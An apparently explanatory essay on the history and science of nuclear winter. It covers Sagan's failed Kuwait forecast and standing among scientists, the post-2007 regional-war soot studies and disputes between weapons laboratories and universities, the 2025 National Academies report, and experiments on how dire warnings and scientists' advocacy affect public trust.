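Sagan plainly admitted the error in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). In a passage quoted by the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap, he wrote that temperatures over the Gulf had dropped by 4 to 6°C but that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared". This explanation is incomplete. The forecast in his newspaper article had not depended on smoke reaching the stratosphere, and it also failed because the fires made less soot than expected and the smoke probably lasted only days.

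### Sagan's standing among scientists

In July 1992, the Dallas Morning News article *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* joked that the fires had "burned" both Sagan and King Hussein of Jordan. Hussein had warned that the fires would speed up global warming. The National Academy of Sciences refused to elect Sagan that year.

Diamond (1997), in *Kinship With The Stars*, writes that Sagan was among the 60 candidates with the most votes in the postal ballot. Members usually accept those candidates at the annual meeting without further discussion, but they held a special vote on Sagan and rejected him, which had happened to very few people in the academy's history.

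The accounts of the vote give reasons other than nuclear winter or Kuwait. Benford writes in *Popular & Pilloried* that the astronomers supported Sagan and the opposition came from other fields, notably particle physics, where members disliked his public persona. His biographer William Poundstone attributed the snub to "envy and resentment" in an interview for Vergano's *Who Was Carl Sagan?* (2014). Morrison writes in *Carl Sagan* (2014), the academy's own memoir, that the nuclear winter disputes made Sagan many enemies, but does not connect them to the vote. Some members may well have voted against him because of nuclear winter, but the academy keeps its elections secret, so nobody can say how many.

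Critics of nuclear winter repeated complaints that Sagan's colleagues had made about him long before 1983. Morrison (2007) reports in *Man for the Cosmos* that Harvard denied Sagan tenure in 1967, when some colleagues already thought he promoted himself and pandered to the public. In 1980, when his television series *Cosmos* made him a celebrity, *Time* reported complaints that he overstated his case and blurred "the line between fact and speculation".

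Later accounts can easily attribute Sagan's earlier troubles to the nuclear winter controversy. Vergano links the threats that led Cornell to hide Sagan's office number partly to angry critics of nuclear winter. But Morrison, a former student of Sagan's, dates the threats and the removal of Sagan's name from his door to the period after *Cosmos*, before the TTAPS paper existed.

Sagan did choose to make one professional sacrifice because of the nuclear issue. Morrison recounts in the memoir that at an annual meeting of the team planning the cameras for the Galileo mission to Jupiter, Sagan said he could do no more work on it because all his time was committed to "saving the world from nuclear war".

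The campaign also brought him honours. The encyclopedia entry *Sagan, Carl* lists awards from religious, peace and disarmament groups between 1986 and 1988. In 1994 the academy that had rejected him gave him its Public Welfare Medal, its highest honour according to Sankaran's *NAS Honors Sagan And 14 Other Science Achievers*. The medal rewards the use of science for the public good, so the academy could honour his public work even though many members did not want him as a colleague.

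Crutzen helped to start the research on nuclear smoke and shared the alarming forecast for Kuwait, yet he won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995 for his work on ozone. He was much less famous than Sagan. One comparison cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that fame did more than the forecasts to turn scientists against Sagan. The term "Sagan effect" also refers to popularising in general, naming the suspicion that scientists who address the public must be weak researchers. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* calls the label unfair because Sagan published about one journal article a month throughout his career.

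### Why official interest faded

Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for the American government's loss of interest:

- The Cold War ended, and a large nuclear war seemed much less likely.
- Nobody agreed on what to do. Deep cuts looked impractical or dangerous to many officials, and they were unsure how new targeting rules would affect deterrence.
- The science remained unsettled, which made it easy to dismiss a finding with inconvenient implications.
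- Politics had surrounded the subject from the start, which gave officials an excuse to ignore it.

They give the most weight to the end of the Cold War. The list of works they reviewed allows a rough check on the timing. The table below separates studies that worked out the smoke's effects on climate from everything else on the list, including hearings, intelligence reports and magazine articles.

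| Years | Full climate studies | Other works |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | 6 | 7 |
| 1985–86 | 2 | 10 |
| 1987–91 | 4 | 3 |
| 1992–93 | 0 | 1 |
| 1994–2006 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are small, and the list leaves out studies of single steps such as soot production, but they show two separate declines. Political argument dropped sharply after 1986, while the Soviet Union still existed and both arsenals were enormous. Full climate studies had already fallen to about one a year by 1985, continued at roughly that rate until 1991, and then stopped.

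The end of the Cold War fits the second decline well but came too late to explain the first. The other three explanations all applied in 1984 and 1985, when official interest was at its height, so something else must have changed around 1986. Thompson and Schneider published their milder results that year, and the Pentagon had by then answered Congress without changing any policy. A legislator who had held hearings and received two unsatisfactory reports had few obvious next steps. This is a guess from the timing, but it makes policy deadlock a more likely cause of the early decline than it first appears.

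Deadlock and politicisation also help explain why interest stayed low. Scouras and colleagues point out that nuclear dangers returned to public attention in the 2000s, as India and Pakistan enlarged their arsenals and North Korea developed nuclear weapons, but official concern about nuclear winter did not revive. They add that the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention away from most nuclear issues other than terrorism.

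They do not include Kuwait among their explanations. The fires cannot have caused the decline of the 1980s, and the last full climate study on their list appeared in 1991, the year of the fires. The failed forecast may have discouraged scientists or funders after that, but the Soviet Union dissolved the same year, so the publication counts cannot separate the two effects.

### The episode as an argument against climate science

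Doubts about the Kuwait forecasts quickly spread to others. In January 1992 Discover wrote that many people might wonder whether to listen to such "apocalyptic weathermen" when they warned of global warming. The magazine answered that the world still needed climate modellers.

The novelist Michael Crichton gave a different answer in "Aliens Cause Global Warming", a lecture at the California Institute of Technology in January 2003. He described nuclear winter as a weak theory that had succeeded through a catchy name and a media campaign, and called the Kuwait forecast its final embarrassment. He argued that scientists had been afraid to criticise the theory, and that the same habits had since corrupted research on second-hand smoke and global warming.

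Crichton was right about the forecast and the publicity, but scientists had openly criticised nuclear winter throughout the 1980s and had revised the theory themselves. The Kuwait forecast is also a poor argument against climate models in general, because British and German simulations gave roughly the right answer before the smoke had spread. The forecast was wrong mainly about the amount of soot, its height and its removal by rain, and none of these errors shows that estimates of warming from carbon dioxide are too high.

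Others have continued to use the episode. In an account published by the Independent Institute, Singer called nuclear winter "politics disguised as science" and said that analysing it had helped his later research on global warming. American Thinker's *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018) treats the fires as a test of Sagan's model. The fires gave Singer a good example but probably did not change his mind, because he had disputed environmental warnings since the 1970s. It is not known whether they changed anyone else's mind.

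The attacks may have affected climate scientists more than the public. Smithsonian magazine cites the climate scientist Michael Mann, who writes that such tactics have led his colleagues to emphasise best-case scenarios. If he is right, some of them have understated the risks for fear of overstating them as Sagan did.

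## The return of the research, 2007 to 2026

Full climate studies of nuclear war resumed in 2007, and most dealt with a much smaller war than the earlier studies had. Toon and Turco of TTAPS had made rough calculations about smoke from a war between India and Pakistan and realised that they needed a climate modeller. Alan Robock of Rutgers University was already simulating volcanic eruptions with Luke Oman, a doctoral student, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who had co-written the first Soviet study of nuclear winter.

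### A hundred small bombs

In *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), Robock, Oman and colleagues assumed that India and Pakistan would each drop 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, on the other's most populated urban areas. The total yield was 1.5 megatons, or 0.03 percent of the world's arsenal at the time. They put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere over the region and simulated the following ten years. In the model, the Earth's average surface temperature was 1.25°C below normal for several years and still 0.5°C below normal after a decade. Precipitation fell by about 10 percent.

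The 1.25°C drop is an average over the whole globe, oceans included, and it lasts for years. It is not directly comparable with the larger drops reported in the 1980s, which were for land and usually covered days or weeks. The cooling after Tambora was smaller than 1.25°C and lasted only about a year, but it still ruined harvests.

The long duration was the main new finding. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it almost to the top of the stratosphere, where nothing removes it quickly. Earlier models could not show this because their atmospheres stopped at about 38 km or lower, and most ran for only weeks or months. In the new model, which reached 80 km, the soot took six years to fall to 37 percent of its original amount, while volcanic particles took one year. At those rates, about 43 percent of the soot would still be aloft after five years, compared with less than 1 percent of the volcanic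 particles.

The 5 Tg figure deserves some suspicion. In *South Asian Threat?*, a magazine article written with Toon, Robock described the choice as "being conservative", but 5 Tg is the top of the 1 to 5 Tg range that the 2007 paper gives for this war. The group also ran the model with 1 Tg and found about a fifth of the effect, which would be a cooling of roughly 0.25°C.

In a companion paper, *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) returned to war between the superpowers. They wrote that the label "nuclear autumn" had led some people in policy circles to think scientists had disproved the theory. With 150 Tg of smoke, their model cooled the globe by 7 to 8°C for years, more than the roughly 5°C of the last ice age, and cut precipitation by 45 percent. Night-time temperatures in Ukraine stayed below freezing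 for more than two years in the model. With 50 Tg, the effects were about half as large, which they considered too mild to call nuclear winter.

These results revived the prediction of prolonged frost, which 1980s models had weakened, but only for a very large amount of smoke. Robock and his co-authors equated 150 Tg of smoke with the use of every nuclear weapon in the world, and 50 Tg with the use of a third of them. They did not calculate the total amount of smoke themselves, and they called it the greatest uncertainty.

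Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, simulated the same India–Pakistan war with a model that included atmospheric chemistry. The soot lasted even longer, taking 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its initial amount. Cooling reached 1.6°C after five years and persisted for more than 25, because the oceans and sea ice recover slowly. In a conference abstract, Mills and colleagues also projected that frosts would shorten growing seasons by 10 to 40 days a year for five years, and that the summer ultraviolet index at middle latitudes would rise by 30 to 80 percent. Even very small warheads could damage the ozone layer, because the harm comes from the smoke.

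### Fuel load, firestorms and the height of the smoke

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, studied the same war with the same climate model that Mills had used. They found modest changes in climate in the first few years and little after that. "None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect," they wrote, as quoted by Scouras and colleagues. The two teams differed over how much smoke would rise high enough to last.

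Toon and his co-authors had estimated the fuel in a city from its population density and assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima. A hundred bombs would then burn 1,300 square kilometres. To supply 5 Tg of soot, each square metre would have to produce about 3.8 kilograms. In the 1990 TTAPS update, an average of 2.1 percent of the fuel became soot. At that rate, 3.8 kilograms of soot requires about 180 kilograms of fuel per square metre, even if rain removes none of the soot. TTAPS had assumed 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre for inner cities and 15 for suburbs. With 15 kilograms, the same hundred fires would produce about 0.4 Tg of soot.

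So the 5 Tg estimate requires the bombs to hit very densely built places. That is at least consistent with a scenario where each side attacks the other's most crowded districts.

The fuel load also affects the height of the smoke. Dense fuel releases more heat from each square metre, which makes a firestorm more likely, and a firestorm's central column can carry soot to the upper troposphere or higher. Thin fuel tends to burn along a moving front that produces a weaker plume, and rain removes much of the smoke. A firestorm also needs light winds and fairly flat ground, and rubble from the blast can smother the fuel. (Intense fires may produce less smoke for each ton of fuel, but their smoke is blacker.)

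The Los Alamos team had surveyed the combustible material in particular places and simulated the fire itself, instead of assuming a starting height for the smoke. This method was better, but the result depended on which place they chose to simulate. In 2019 Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the simulated fire was "not typical of the type of mass fire likely to result" from an attack on dense Indian and Pakistani cities.

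In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at Livermore, the other main weapons design laboratory, also simulated the fires, varying the fuel load to see how it changed the height of the smoke. The simulated smoke rose higher than in earlier studies and cooled the climate more than Reisner had found, but the effects did not last as long as Mills had calculated.

| Study | Source of the smoke's height | Result for the India–Pakistan war |
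|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Assumed: upper troposphere | 1.25°C cooling for years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Assumed: upper troposphere | Up to 1.6°C; cooling for more than 25 years |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Simulated fire | Modest changes for a few years |
| Livermore, 2020 | Simulated fires with several fuel loads | Larger than Los Alamos, shorter than Mills |

Robock's group had tested a lower starting height in 2007. When they released the soot a kilometre or two above the ground, about half of it disappeared within 15 days, but the sun lifted the rest into the stratosphere. If the model is right about lifting, low smoke would therefore reduce the cooling without preventing it. But each box in the model was more than 400 km across, and the group acknowledged that this might be too coarse to represent rising smoke. The Kuwaiti smoke, in a plume about 40 km wide, had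 hardly risen. The group cited finer simulations in which plumes like those from Kuwait mix with clean air and stop rising, while much larger plumes from burning cities keep rising. This answer is reasonable, but it again requires large, intense fires.

Several other groups have simulated similar amounts of smoke and found similar cooling. Their agreement is good evidence of how 5 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere would affect the climate, but weak evidence that a war would put that much there. The agreement among the first models in 1983 had the same limitation. The Nautilus Institute's *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict Between India and Pakistan*, which compares the Los Alamos and Rutgers work, lists questions that researchers would have to answer to reach a definitive conclusion.

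### From cooling to famine

In 2022, Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated how many people would starve after nuclear wars that produced 5 to 150 Tg of soot. They combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock. The journalist Norman Solomon (2025), in *Nuclear Winter or Climate-Change Summer, What a Choice!*, quotes their estimate that more than 5 billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, give about 6 billion for the 150 Tg case and say that famine could threaten 1 to 2 billion people after smaller wars.

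The 6 billion figure comes from a calculation that assumes all international trade in food stops. It also assumes that people eat their stored food within months, waste none of it, slaughter half the livestock in the first year and eat half the crops that would have fed the animals. The calculation then estimates how many people each country's remaining calories could support at normal activity, and counts everyone else as starving.

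Martin had complained that the 1983 biology paper ignored obvious ways of coping, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to animals, which Xia's group included. Assuming perfect rationing is also optimistic, since sharing the food equally could leave everyone with too little to survive. The estimate leaves out damage to transport, fertiliser supplies and public order, as well as fallout and ultraviolet light, all of which would increase the toll. However, assuming a complete end to trade is pessimistic for the smaller wars. Another study found that a 5 Tg war would reduce the world's production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12 percent in the first year. Much of the harm would then depend on whether exporters kept selling.

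The prediction of famine now has much more detailed support, but the estimated death toll for the largest war still depends on 150 Tg of soot reaching the stratosphere.

### What the National Academies declined to estimate

In a defence law for fiscal year 2021, Congress asked the National Academies to review the whole subject. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, came out on 25 June 2025. The committee included scientists from universities and from the Livermore and Oak Ridge national laboratories. It also had access to classified information about how the government models smoke from nuclear explosions.

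The committee proposed four war scenarios for future studies, using 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the smoke, cooling or deaths that each would cause. Its assignment excluded radioactive fallout.

The National Academies explained why precise estimates were out of reach. Scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but they know much less about which targets a government would choose, how a bombed city would burn and how societies would respond. The committee noted the paradox that policymakers most need answers on the subjects with the greatest uncertainty.

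Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the study's launch, committee members advised researchers to focus less on extremes and more on the "realm of possible outcomes." Their main example was the assumption in some earlier studies that a country would fire its entire arsenal. The committee thought it more plausible that a country would fire about half, because it would hold some weapons back to deter other countries. Committee members also said that only larger wars were likely to put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that the result of a smaller war would depend on the circumstances.

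This is sensible advice about scenarios, and researchers can follow it and still study severe outcomes. A war that uses half the arsenals could still be very bad if the cities burn readily. But the advice counts against using the 150 Tg case as the standard picture of nuclear war, at least where that figure assumes the use of every weapon.

Robock, Xia and Mian read the same report as support for their view, quoting its statement that nuclear winter could "alter life on Earth to a degree never seen before in human history". They conclude that scientists no longer need to ask whether nuclear war could have severe environmental effects, only how to model them better. Their conclusion is fair if "could" means only that the effects are possible. But whether a given war would cause a nuclear winter depends on how much soot would reach the stratosphere, and the Academies left that question open.

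### How uncertainty grows along a chain

The committee wrote that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the effects on society. A simple example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that 5 Tg is the best estimate of the soot that reaches the stratosphere, and that it is the product of four factors:

soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share that becomes soot × share that reaches the stratosphere

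Suppose also that the true value of each of the four factors is either double or half its estimate. If all four are double, the true amount is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 times the estimate. If all four are half, it is one-sixteenth of the estimate. The highest result is therefore 256 times the lowest, even though none of the four is off by more than a factor of two.

| Factors that are double the estimate | Combinations | Soot (Tg) |
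|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Most combinations are much closer to the middle. If double and half are equally likely and the errors are independent, there is a 14 in 16 chance that the true amount is between 1.25 and 20 Tg, and a 1 in 16 chance that it is 80 Tg. The 80 Tg figure, which requires every factor to take its worst value, is a real possibility, but readers will be misled if they take it as a forecast. Reporting only 5 Tg hides that possibility.

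In a real war the errors would probably not be independent. A city with less fuel than expected makes less soot, and its cooler fire lifts a smaller share of that soot into the stratosphere. Both factors are then overestimated, which makes the extremes more likely than the table suggests. This is one reason the Los Alamos and Rutgers results are so far apart.

The Academies recommended a series of comparison projects, in which several teams run their models with the same inputs. The teams working on fires would give every climate team the same lower and upper limits for the smoke. Researchers could then tell whether two forecasts differ because of the climate models or because of their inputs. In the dispute over modeling an India–Pakistan war, both sides could simulate a fire in the same district of Karachi.

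### The ban treaty and the UN panel

Around 2010, many countries without nuclear weapons began to challenge deterrence directly, arguing that the humanitarian consequences of using the weapons were unacceptable. Their campaign led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which was adopted at the United Nations in 2017 and bans developing, testing, stockpiling, using or threatening to use them. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, calls the prospect of severe climatic disruption an important part of the signatories' rationale.

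The India–Pakistan studies suited this campaign better than a warning of human extinction would have. They gave a government in Africa or South America a specific reason to object to other countries' weapons, since a war it had no part in could ruin its harvests. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested the Bravo bomb, also used the research, submitting the 2014 paper by Mills and colleagues as the first annex in its case against Pakistan at the International Court of Justice. The court ruled in 2016 that it had no jurisdiction.

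A hundred countries have now joined the treaty, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and no successor is in prospect. The research has therefore helped the case against nuclear weapons among governments that have none, but it has had no visible effect on the arsenals.

The campaign also led to a new scientific study. According to an opinion article on Common Dreams, Ireland and New Zealand proposed a resolution to create an independent panel of 21 members to examine the effects of nuclear war on local, regional and planetary scales. The General Assembly approved it in December 2024. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, and the United States abstained. The previous UN study of the subject dates from 1988.

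In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that the panel was preparing to submit its report to the General Assembly in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from a scientists' arms control organisation, still described the work as under way on 3 November. Unlike the National Academies, the panel will cover fallout.

### Do the findings follow institutional interests?

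Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, argues that scientists have generally split over nuclear winter according to where they work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have found severe effects, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore have questioned them. He points out that the weapons laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, which would be harder to defend if even a successful first strike ruined the attacker's harvests.

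The laboratories' case is mainly technical. Their teams calculated how a fire would develop and how high its smoke would rise, whereas earlier studies had assumed both. Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos, also told the Academies' committee in 2023 that the subject had implications for national security and that scientists needed to be "very even handed". Ross takes this to mean that Dubey prefers moderate estimates whatever the evidence shows. Dubey doesn't say that in the words Ross quotes. But Ross has some reason to think Dubey had strategy in mind, because Dubey had been answering a question about how soot settles and brought up the "fear of not using" nuclear weapons himself.

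The historical record only partly fits Ross's pattern. Livermore's internal 1983 study found severe cooling, and modellers at Los Alamos showed in the 1980s that smoke could lift itself. Thompson and Schneider, who published the milder "autumn" results, worked at a civilian research centre. In 2020 Livermore found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though the two weapons laboratories should have agreed if institutional interest determined the results.

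Both sides have interests, and Ross accepts that neither has been politically neutral. According to Scouras and colleagues, the funders of recent studies include a Swiss government task force on disarmament, Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the American weapons laboratories, paid for the Los Alamos and Livermore studies. Knowing who funded a study gives readers a good reason to check its assumptions about fuel, but doesn't show whether those assumptions are right.

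Ross is more convincing about how the scientists work. He says the laboratories have far more resources than universities but do not collaborate with university researchers, who learn of the laboratories' projects from conferences and publications. Shared fire experiments would do more to settle the dispute than further argument about motives.

### Calls for disarmament and the official response

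The scientists who revived the research still pair their findings with calls for disarmament. In their paper on the larger war, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov wrote that "only nuclear disarmament will completely remove the possibility" of an environmental catastrophe. As a first step, they wanted the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals immediately to the size of the British, French and Chinese arsenals, about 200 to 350 weapons each. Mills and colleagues wrote that knowing the effects of 100 small weapons "should motivate the elimination" of all the others.

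These recommendations go further than Sagan's because the estimated danger now begins with much smaller wars. Sagan wanted to cut the arsenals below a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads and thought a force of that size could still deter an attack. If 100 small bombs can cause a global food crisis, no arsenal large enough to threaten many cities is safe for the rest of the world. The argument for abolition therefore depends heavily on the disputed estimate of 5 Tg of soot. If the figure were 1 Tg or less, the case for stopping at deep cuts would be much stronger.

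Both 2007 papers also credit the idea of nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race, though the one on the larger war adds that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had compared the idea's influence with that of other causes.

In August 2026, Robock, Xia and Mian made more modest requests. They asked Congress to require the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency to model the effects it now leaves out and use the results in planning. They also praised the ban treaty as a way to act on disarmament. Mian helps direct a Princeton programme whose work, by their account, influenced the UN vote to create the panel.

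Talk of extinction has returned as well. According to the Bulletin, Toon and Robock's 2025 book, *Earth in Flames*, draws parallels between the death of the dinosaurs and the possible extinction of humanity. In his abstract for an October 2026 lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Toon says that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach "the population of the planet", but that they are difficult to predict. The famine calculations fall well short of extinction, with a large minority surviving even in the 150 Tg case.

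American officials have mostly said nothing about the new studies. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on them and no visible interest from India or Pakistan. The Academies' study was an exception, though Congress had to order it. Its preface opens with Weinberger's 1985 statement that the possible climatic effects only strengthen the case for preventing nuclear war. Schiff calls the statement a distraction in the blog *Nuclear Winter Update*.

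According to Robock, Xia and Mian, some strategists argue that too much attention to the humanitarian effects of nuclear war could weaken deterrence, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would hold back for fear of damaging the climate. Seitz had made much the same argument about NATO in 1986. This explains why a government might avoid discussing the subject in public, but not why it would avoid researching it.

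The Pentagon has done little to find out. A 2024 Academies report found that the Pentagon's models of nuclear war covered only the prompt military effects, especially blast, and some of the fallout. That scope is only slightly broader than what government auditors found in 1986. Toon wrote in his lecture abstract that no federal agency had set up the research programme the Academies recommended in 2025, and that nobody had yet measured the smoke from burning buildings.

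## Experiments on dire warnings and on scientists who advocate

The newer research on nuclear winter has reached few people. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports a January 2023 survey of 1,500 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. Only 1.6 percent of the British respondents and 5.2 percent of the Americans said recent academic studies had given them a good understanding of nuclear winter. More of them, 5.4 and 9.1 percent, credited the debates of the 1980s. Forty years later, Carl Sagan's campaign had apparently contributed more to public awareness than fifteen years of newer papers.

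People can remember a warning that didn't change their minds. The 1980s had one nuclear winter campaign and no comparison group that missed it. An experiment can create such a group by showing a warning to only some people, chosen at random.

Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons is limited. For *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) screened 18,505 search results for studies published since the Cold War and kept 256. They found renewed interest but not yet a coherent research community, and only some evidence that the field was moving beyond scattered, one-off studies.

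### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

Ingram, who works at a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, built an experiment into the poll. After answering the questions about nuclear winter, the 1,500 participants looked at two infographics for one minute. These summarised the 2022 famine study by Xia and colleagues and noted that its scale was still controversial. Another 1,500 people saw neither the questions nor the infographics.

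Everyone then read two invented news reports. In them, Ukraine fires missiles deep into Russia, and Russia explodes three 15-kiloton nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Ingram asked participants how much they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| Group | Support for a nuclear strike, not informed | Support, informed | Drop (percentage points) |
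|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 |
| All Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 |
| American Democrats | 24.6% | 15.8% | 8.8 |
| British Conservatives | 33.3% | 22.3% | 11.0 |

Ingram calls these results statistically significant at the 95 percent level, but the counts do not support that for either country as a whole. If the infographics had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 percent of the time in the American sample and 15 percent in the British one. Pooling the two countries lowers the figure to about 2 percent, so the infographics probably reduced support, by roughly three percentage points.

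The report emphasises the larger drops among people who had voted for the governing parties. In the American sample, the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30, from 96 to 66, while the national total fell by 27, so support among all other Americans did not fall. Democrats may have been more willing to believe the warning, but anyone who compares enough subgroups will find a large difference by chance.

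The effect is also hard to attribute to the climate information in particular. The infographics covered the people a war would kill directly as well as those who would starve. Ingram had also just asked the informed group how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation in a war between the United States and Russia, which might itself have made them more cautious. A better comparison group would have answered the same questions and looked at infographics about blast alone. Ingram did ask participants how much the risk of global famine had influenced their choices, but the report does not give their answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

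Other concrete details about nuclear war have a similar effect. In two experiments by Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells, summarised by War Prevention Initiative, vivid information about the effects of an attack on a city and an explicit risk of retaliation each reduced support for a nuclear strike. Nuclear winter is a vivid consequence that also harms the attacker, so a modest drop in support is about what one would expect.

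Frightening messages affect people differently. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes an older experiment in which arousing fear made women more active on the nuclear arms issue and men less active. Reporting only the average could have hidden both effects.

### Does advocacy cost scientists the public's trust?

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. The post promoted an interview in which, in some versions, Wilson discussed new evidence or the pros and cons of several policies. In others, he called for action in general or for one particular policy. A member of the team describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, and The Scientist's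 *The Science of Science Advocacy* reports 1,235 participants.

Wilson's credibility fell only when he argued for building more nuclear plants. It did not noticeably suffer when he argued for cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations. Trust in the wider scientific community also held up. People seem to have reacted more to the policy than to the advocacy itself. The climate scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without considering the repercussions.

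Opinion surveys also show that support for scientists' advocacy depends on the policy. In a 2021 survey cited in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026), 74 percent of Americans and 70 percent of Germans thought climate scientists should advocate for specific climate policies. When a survey described in Scientific American asked about carbon taxes, only 62 percent of Americans and 51 percent of Germans supported such advocacy.

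Van Sebille and colleagues ran an experiment with 996 Dutch adults. Half read a neutral text from a professor about the climate benefits of replacing garden tiles with plants. The other half read a version in which the professor spoke from personal experience and urged them to "get rid of those garden tiles!" Readers rated the advocating professor slightly more credible, and the published significance level implies a gap of about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.18 standard deviations. Most of the gain came from readers seeing the professor as more sensitive and caring, not more expert. The advocacy did not make readers feel more called to change their gardens, which was the purpose of the text.

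In the first study of *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other gave public lectures and spoke to the media as a neutral expert. Participants judged the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but no less persuasive. The effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call small.

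In the second study, 636 Americans compared two scientists, one who had been arrested for helping to block trains and one who only did research and taught. Participants saw the arrested scientist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they also trusted that scientist's whole field less. Thürmer and colleagues conclude that activism has "small but reliable costs". Because each participant saw both scientists, the contrast was probably sharper than in ordinary life, where people rarely read about two such scientists side by side.

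Another American experiment, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, varied whether a news article about a climate protest mentioned a scientist endorsing it or taking part. This made no difference to any outcome. But only 29 percent of participants who read about a scientist's involvement mentioned it when describing the article, so many may not have noticed it.

A small average effect can hide opposite reactions in different groups. Van Sebille and colleagues found that advocacy raised the professor's credibility among people worried about climate change and tended to lower it among those who were not. Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey taken before and after the 2017 March for Science, in which liberals came to view scientists more favourably and conservatives less favourably. Carl Sagan's campaign may likewise have pleased people who already opposed Reagan's arms policy and annoyed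 those who supported it. In that case, a scientist who needed to persuade the administration could have lost credibility with it even if the average effect was near zero.

These experiments also measure public opinion, while most of the evidence that the campaign damaged Sagan's reputation concerns other scientists. Emanuel and Rathjens knew the field and objected to how its findings had reached the public. Participants' reactions to a Facebook post by an invented professor cannot show how a real scientist's colleagues would have reacted.

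### Worst cases and ranges

A scientist can give a dire forecast without advocating anything, so the effects of presentation need to be tested separately from those of advocacy. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Lauren Howe and colleagues had a representative sample of Americans read predictions of sea-level rise. Some versions added the worst case, and others added both the best and the worst case. Including both cases increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of the message, but adding only the worst case did not.

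This favours SCOPE's ranges over the worst-case approach of the 1983 biology paper. But the benefit disappeared when people also read that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to quantify the full effects. Nuclear winter forecasts have the same problem, because a candid forecaster has to admit that nobody knows how a bombed city would burn, and that admission may undo some of the trust gained by giving a range.

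### The radical flank effect

Social movements usually contain moderates and radicals, and the radicals can affect how much support the moderates get. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the radicals discredit the whole movement.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested whether a radical faction can increase support for a moderate one in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, they kept the moderate group the same and separately varied the radical group's tactics, such as damaging property, and its agenda. Radical tactics increased support for the moderates, who seemed less radical by contrast, but a radical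 agenda did not have this effect.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported a similar pattern outside the laboratory in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study did not use random assignment, so something else could have caused both changes.

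The experimental evidence gives little support to the idea that Sagan and Ehrlich acted as a radical flank, whose talk of extinction made a nuclear freeze look modest. Sagan's call for deep cuts was a radical demand, but in experiments radical demands do little for moderates, and the group used the conventional tactics of magazine articles, conferences and testimony to Congress.

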